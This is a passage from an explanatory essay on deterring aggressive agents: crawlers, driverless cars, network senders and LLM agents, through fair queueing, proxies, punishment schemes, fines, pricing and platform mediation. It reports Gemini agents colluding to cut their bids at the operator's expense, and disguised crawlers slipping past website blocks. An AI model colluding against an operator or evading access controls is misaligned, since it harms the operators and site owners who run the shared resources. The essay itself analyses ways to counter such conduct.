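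Tesla made a clearer choice when it gave its driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, a setting that let the car roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla removed the feature in 2022 in a recall of nearly 54,000 cars after discussions with NHTSA. In October 2025 the company added a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

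Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 reports of traffic violations that included running red lights. Those reports came before the new profile, so they are not evidence of its effect.

The published safety data do not settle the question for Waymo either. A 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. That is strong evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but the data end in January 2025, before most of the reported change. Crash counts also leave out pedestrians who wait at the kerb because a car didn't slow down.

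### Who pays, and who can answer

| | Crawlers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the cost of a clash | The website and its readers | People in and around the car, and the operator through damages and lost permits |
| Can the other side recognise the agent? | Often not | Usually |
| Who can answer? | The site, with blocks, puzzles or charges | Other road users at once, then police, regulators and courts |

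A driverless car's operator bears some of the loss from a crash, so it has a reason to limit aggression even where enforcement is weak. In September 2025, for example, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. California has since given police a way to report such violations to the company and the state, starting in July 2026. By contrast, the operator of a disguised crawler risks little more than a failed request, and can then try again from another address.

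Driverless cars therefore face a counterpart to the injury that Hawks risk in the Hawk-Dove game, while web crawlers face hardly any. The comparison fits Tesla's driving profiles less well, because the company sells the faster setting but the supervising driver carries much of the legal responsibility.

No one has measured an equilibrium for either crawlers or driverless cars. For crawlers, researchers would need to track the share of aggressive ones over time and what each kind gains, but the counts miss the disguised crawlers, which matter most. Kim and colleagues measured how crawlers responded to rules on one website over eight weeks. For cars, one company's software update can change its whole fleet overnight, so a rise in assertiveness may reflect a product decision rather than copying. To find out whether assertiveness is an advantage, researchers would have to compare journey times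 and near misses for cautious and assertive cars on the same streets, and observe whether pedestrians and other drivers adapted in response.

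## What makes ignoring a convention stop paying?

An aggressive strategy spreads only while it gains more than restraint, so a lasting remedy has to change what agents gain. The operator of a shared resource can divide it so that taking more brings no benefit, or charge for its use. Other agents or an authority can punish aggressors, and a platform can influence which agents people deploy. Some tie-breaking rules, such as the Bourgeois strategy, persist without these measures because their followers already fight back.

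### Dividing the resource so that greed gains nothing

If all the senders on an internet link share one queue, a sender that transmits faster fills more of the queue and gets more of the link. Fair queueing, which John Nagle proposed in 1985, removes that advantage. The router takes these steps:

1. It puts arriving packets into a separate queue for each sender.
2. It sends one packet from each queue in turn, skipping empty queues.
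3. When a sender's queue is full, it discards new packets from that sender only.

If packets differ in size, the router can count bytes instead, so large packets bring no advantage. The table shows how two senders, A and B, would divide a 10 Mbps link. The figures for the shared queue are based on the assumption that each sender gets capacity in proportion to what it sends.

| A sends | B sends | Shared queue: A gets | Shared queue: B gets | Fair queueing: A gets | Fair queueing: B gets |
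|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 2 | 8 |

With a shared queue, B gains 2.5 Mbps by tripling its rate, which gives A a reason to do the same. With fair queueing, B gets 5 Mbps whether it sends at 5 or 15 Mbps, and the surplus only lengthens B's own queue. B can still use any capacity A leaves idle. If losing packets harms B even slightly, aggressive senders do worse than restrained ones however many senders are aggressive, so aggression dies out.

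Fair queueing works only if the router can tell senders apart. If it gives each connection its own queue and B opens four connections to A's one, B gets 8 Mbps and A gets 2. A crawler that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses could do the same on a far larger scale. Giving each customer one queue prevents this, but a university with thousands of users may then get no more than one household. Only the owner of the busy link can install fair queueing, and the packets the router discards have already used capacity on earlier links.

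### Scheduling LLM agents through a proxy

*HiveMind* begins with an April 2026 incident in which eleven coding agents shared one API key. Three lost their connections and failed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers argue that all eleven would have finished if they had been five seconds apart.

Their remedy is a proxy, a program between the agents and the API that limits how many requests are under way at once. It raises the limit by half a request at each update while responses arrive quickly, and halves it when responses slow down or fail. This follows the internet's convention of slowing down under congestion, but the proxy applies it to all the agents and none of them can opt out. The proxy also resends failed requests after a growing, partly random delay, and stops any agent that has used up its token budget.

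In tests on a simulated API with 10 to 50 agents, 73 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without the proxy and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. With five agents, none failed either way. Runs took longer overall with the proxy, because the agents without it stopped early when they failed.

The simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them, so much of the proxy's benefit came from resending requests. In a scenario with 11 agents, seven failed when the researchers switched off resending, but none failed when they switched off only the limit on simultaneous requests. With the complete proxy, no agents failed in that test and two failed in another run of the same scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

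The tests included no selfish agent. The proxy limits the total number of simultaneous requests but doesn't limit each agent's share, so an agent that sent many at once would probably still get more than its share until its budget ran out. The proxy also controls only the agents whose owner routes them through it, which suits a single company but not an API that serves many companies.

*DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford student project by Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De, compares a shared queue, agents that each back off separately, and a third method that gives priority to the session with the fewest requests pending. The students ran 30 sessions of 11 requests each on OpenAI's API, under limits that they set themselves. The table shows the average time in seconds to complete a session.

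| Limit and arrivals | Separate backoff | Shared queue | Priority to fewest pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, steady | 745 | 729 | 479 |
| Requests, bursty | 601 | 648 | 421 |
| Tokens, steady | 897 | 826 | 647 |
| Tokens, bursty | 870 | 720 | 594 |

When requests were scarce, agents that backed off separately hit the limit six times as often as agents in a shared queue, but in one of the four settings they still finished sooner. Priority had a much larger effect. With 200 sessions under OpenAI's normal limits, it saved at most 15 per cent, and it was slightly slower when there was little competition.

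Yalcinkaya and colleagues designed the priority rule for speed, but it also discourages flooding. A session with five requests pending has a fifth of the priority of a session with one. An aggressive client could get around this by opening five sessions with one request each, so this rule too depends on knowing which sessions belong to the same client.

### Punishment by other senders

Where no central operator exists, the other users can punish an aggressor themselves. On the simplified wireless channel of Phan and colleagues, senders cannot see how often the others transmit, so each has to judge from its own results. The proposed rule, a review strategy, repeats the same cycle:

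1. During a review phase, each sender transmits at the agreed rate and counts how many of its packets get through.
2. At the end, it tests whether that number is suspiciously low.
3. If the number is acceptable, it keeps to the agreed rate for a fixed period. If not, it transmits in every slot for that period, which blocks everyone else.

In one example, five senders each transmit in a fifth of the slots. The review lasts 23 slots, and the following period lasts 90. A sender punishes the others if none of its packets got through during the review. The design is meant to deter an aggressor that transmits 80 per cent of the time. Without the threat of punishment, that aggressor would get four times as many packets through as by complying.

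The punishment has to last almost four times as long as the review. The aggressor transmits in an extra 60 per cent of slots during the review, but the punishment takes away only the 20 per cent that it would have had by complying. The punishment would therefore have to be three times as long as the review even if the test were always right, and the test's mistakes account for the rest.

According to the formulas of Phan and colleagues, the aggressor escapes punishment after only 2 per cent of reviews. But each sender in a fully compliant group of five has a 14 per cent chance of getting nothing through in 23 slots, so at least one starts an unjustified punishment after 53 per cent of reviews. If only one does, it takes the whole channel for 90 slots and total throughput stays the same. After about 15 per cent of reviews, two or more do, and nothing gets through until the punishment period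 ends. These false alarms reduce the group's throughput by 12 per cent even when nobody is aggressive.

Longer reviews make mistakes rarer and can bring the loss close to zero, but an aggressor then keeps its gains for longer before anyone reacts. A cleverer aggressor can also comply during the review and cheat afterwards. If every sender can see whether each slot was idle, successful or a collision, they all reach the same verdict and can start a new review immediately after a good verdict, which removes the unguarded period. A sender can still relax its compliance near the end of a review it can no longer fail, so the paper suggests judging the most recent slots continuously.

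Review strategies don't need a central operator or a way to identify the rule-breaker. But whenever an agent punishes, rule-followers lose their turns too.

### A measured response on Wi-Fi

In *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (2013), Banchs, Ortin and colleagues tried to make punishment proportionate. About every tenth of a second, each Wi-Fi station measures its own throughput and everyone else's. If the others are getting more, it shortens its waiting times. A second term in the formula that sets these times pulls them back towards the value that is best for the group.

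The two terms balance when the gap between the aggressor and a rule-follower equals the group's total loss divided by the number of stations. Suppose ten stations would get 3 Mbps each if all complied, and one aggressor reduces the total from 30 Mbps to 20. The others respond until the gap is 1 Mbps, a tenth of the total loss. The aggressor then gets 2.9 Mbps and the others get 1.9 each, so the aggressor has lost 0.1 Mbps and each rule-follower has lost 1.1, or 11 times as much.

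Banchs and colleagues prove that if all other stations follow the scheme, a station can't get more throughput in the long run by deviating, even if it changes its strategy over time. When all stations comply, the scheme reduces throughput very little. In simulations with eight stations, each got 3.85 Mbps, compared with 3.86 if all used the best fixed setting.

They also tested the scheme on laptops, with two stations sending to a third. The table shows a station's throughput in Mbps when it follows the scheme and when it uses a fixed contention window of 2, which means it hardly waits before sending.

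| Station's own strategy | Other station follows the scheme | Other station uses a window of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the scheme | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Use a window of 2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

A station whose neighbour follows the scheme does best by following it too. But if it is aggressive instead, it still gets 14.5 Mbps while its neighbour gets 12.4, so a user who compared results only with that neighbour would copy the aggressor. If a large population formed random pairs and users compared results across all of them, aggressive stations would do better once they made up about 34 per cent of the population. The scheme thus turns the contest into something like a Stag Hunt, because it deters the first aggressors but may not restore cooperation once aggression is common.

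Stations need to respond strongly enough to remove an aggressor's advantage quickly, but not so strongly that waiting times become unstable. In a simulation with ten stations, an aggressor lost its advantage within a few tens of seconds. With a response ten times weaker, the aggressor was still getting about 1 Mbps extra after five minutes. With a response ten times stronger, waiting times swung wildly even when all the stations complied. Even at the original strength, a device that needs the channel for only a few seconds could gain from aggression and leave before the others caught up.

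False alarms can do lasting damage under CRISP, an earlier scheme. In a simulated network of 15 compliant stations, a one-second burst of errors made one station misclassify the rest as cheaters. It punished them, they punished it back, and throughput stayed close to zero for the rest of the 300-second run. Under the newer scheme, the stations returned to normal after a short disturbance.

The newer scheme requires each station to know how much every other station is getting. A device that posed as several stations would look like several modest users, so the others might not react.

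### What LLM agents do when they can punish

These protocols punish automatically, but LLM agents have to decide whether punishing is worthwhile. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experiment multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within the group.

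Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens for rewards and punishments. Each cost the giver 1 token, but a reward gave the recipient 1 token and a punishment took away 3. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so an agent could punish a free-rider immediately but could not track its behaviour across rounds.

If all seven agents joined the sanctioning group, a free-rider would gain about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. If the other six each spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, making free-riding unprofitable. But punishment is itself a social dilemma, because each of the six would prefer to let the others pay for it.

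The table compares four models with people who played a similar game in 2006. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so the number of tokens lost to it can be calculated from the average contributions and payoffs.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share in the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Tokens destroyed per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
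| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | about 4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | about 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | about 3 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | about 11 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model mostly rewarded. The four conventional models contributed 69 to 94 per cent of their tokens, and the models trained to reason before answering contributed 27 to 63 per cent. With o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, contributions added about 7.5 tokens per agent per round and punishment destroyed about 10.6, so agents averaged 37 tokens instead of the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

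The agents could always choose the sanctioning group, so these results don't show how much sanctions raised contributions. A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), compared a public goods game with and without punishment and found that punishment didn't increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that contributed more drew more punishment. The agents seemed to punish whoever stood out, starting in the first round. They were not taking revenge, since being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next.

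The 2025 models are now old, and neither study gave agents a stated rule about whom to punish. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that agents with the power to punish will use it against free-riders. Writing the punishment into code, as the Wi-Fi schemes do, would at least ensure that it falls on the behaviour it is meant to deter.

### Penalties from an authority

A central authority can punish an aggressor without relying on volunteers. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts a scheme of this kind that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed for markets with LLM agents. One program monitors market signals for violations, and another imposes penalties that escalate according to fixed rules.

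The less reliably an authority identifies aggressors, the larger the penalty it needs to deter them. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, the first aggressor gains 2 points per contest. If the authority catches aggressors with probability *d* and wrongly accuses restrained agents with probability *f*, a fine deters the first aggressor only if it is at least 2/(*d* − *f*).

If the authority catches half of all aggression and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of restrained agents, the fine has to be about 4.4 points to deter aggression. Restrained agents lose 0.22 points per contest to mistaken fines and average 1.78, well above the 1.2 they would get at the stable mix without enforcement. If the authority wrongly accuses 25 per cent, the fine has to be 8 points, and restrained agents average zero. Enforcement would be worse for them than the aggression it prevents, unless the authority returned the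 fines. The authority also needs a way to collect fines, which is hard if an agent can abandon its account and open another.

### Charging for a share

A price can limit demand without anyone deciding who is breaking a rule. Under the Kelly mechanism, each agent submits a bid, pays it, and gets a share of the resource in proportion to its bid. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, for a net payoff of 0.5. An agent that doubled its bid would get two thirds, worth 1.33, but pay 1, so its payoff would fall to 0.33.

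*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested this with Gemini Pro agents. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff settled at the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then gave agents a prompt for ten rounds, which explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, all would get the same shares for less money, and instructed them to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents cut their bids to 0.2 or less, so the resource cost them almost nothing. If both bid 0.1, each would get a payoff of 0.9.

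The paper presents this as the social optimum, but it leaves out the operator's revenue. Each agent gets half the resource at either price, so the lower bids only move money from the operator to the agents. This restraint is collusive, like that of the petrol stations. It is also fragile, because either agent could increase its payoff from 0.9 to 1.2 by raising its bid from 0.1 to about 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1. When there were more agents and they could see only the total of all bids, they acted erratically and did not reach the collusive outcome. An operator could therefore protect its revenue by keeping individual bids secret.

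False identities also bring no advantage under the Kelly mechanism, because an agent that splits a bid of 0.5 between two accounts gets the same total share for the same total price. Fair queueing doesn't prevent agents from gaining by opening extra accounts.

Agents that would have shared the resource equally anyway now pay for it, 0.5 each for a share worth 1 in the example. The operator could refund the money, but refunding every account equally would make opening extra accounts profitable again. Bids also reflect users' wealth as well as their need for the service. The operator must be able to refuse anyone who doesn't pay, which websites struggle to do when crawlers pose as people.

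### Influencing which agents people deploy

All these remedies act on agents that are already running. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for intervening earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. They treat this choice as a game between the deployers, in which each person's best model, prompt or tools may depend on what the others choose. A mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, can change that game.

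In one of their invented examples, two people choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. At equilibrium, both use cheap models and the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, at 3.91 and 4.23, but neither would stick to that choice. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and they get 4.62 and 3.85. Their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second person is slightly worse off.

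A mediator can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. In the earlier Stag Hunt, leaving always earns 2 and staying alone earns nothing. If a mediator credibly promised 2.5 to any hunter who stayed alone, staying would be better whatever the other hunter did. Both would then stay, and the mediator would owe nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe the same method for two negotiators who have to agree on a message format.

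This works because staying is already an equilibrium and the hunters only lack confidence in each other. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 5 dollars by not giving, so a mediator would have to pay each player more than 5 dollars in every round in which both gave.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from 13 language models that had bargained in pairs. They treated the average results as payoffs in a game where each of two people picks a model. At the only equilibrium, the first person picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both people to Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash increased welfare at equilibrium by 11 per cent. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was also allowed, there was a second equilibrium, with lower welfare than with no limit.

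Vouchers did better in the same calculation. The platform recommended a pair of models and rewarded users if both followed the recommendation. This raised welfare by 30 per cent, and the vouchers cost about 10 per cent of the original welfare. Both results assume that people know the average payoffs and choose accordingly. The platform would also need up-to-date measurements, since a new model could change the equilibrium.

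The platform's own interests are a serious problem, because a company that sells models could present a ban on its competitors as a measure for the common good. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can stifle innovation, encourage people to get around the rules and harm outsiders such as the makers of a banned tool. They also note that decentralised systems often have nobody to enforce payments.

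Controlling which model users choose may not be enough to control aggression, because Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments suggested that the prompt can matter just as much. A platform that hosts the models can easily check which one a user chose, but to regulate aggressive instructions it would have to inspect prompts that users may want to keep private.
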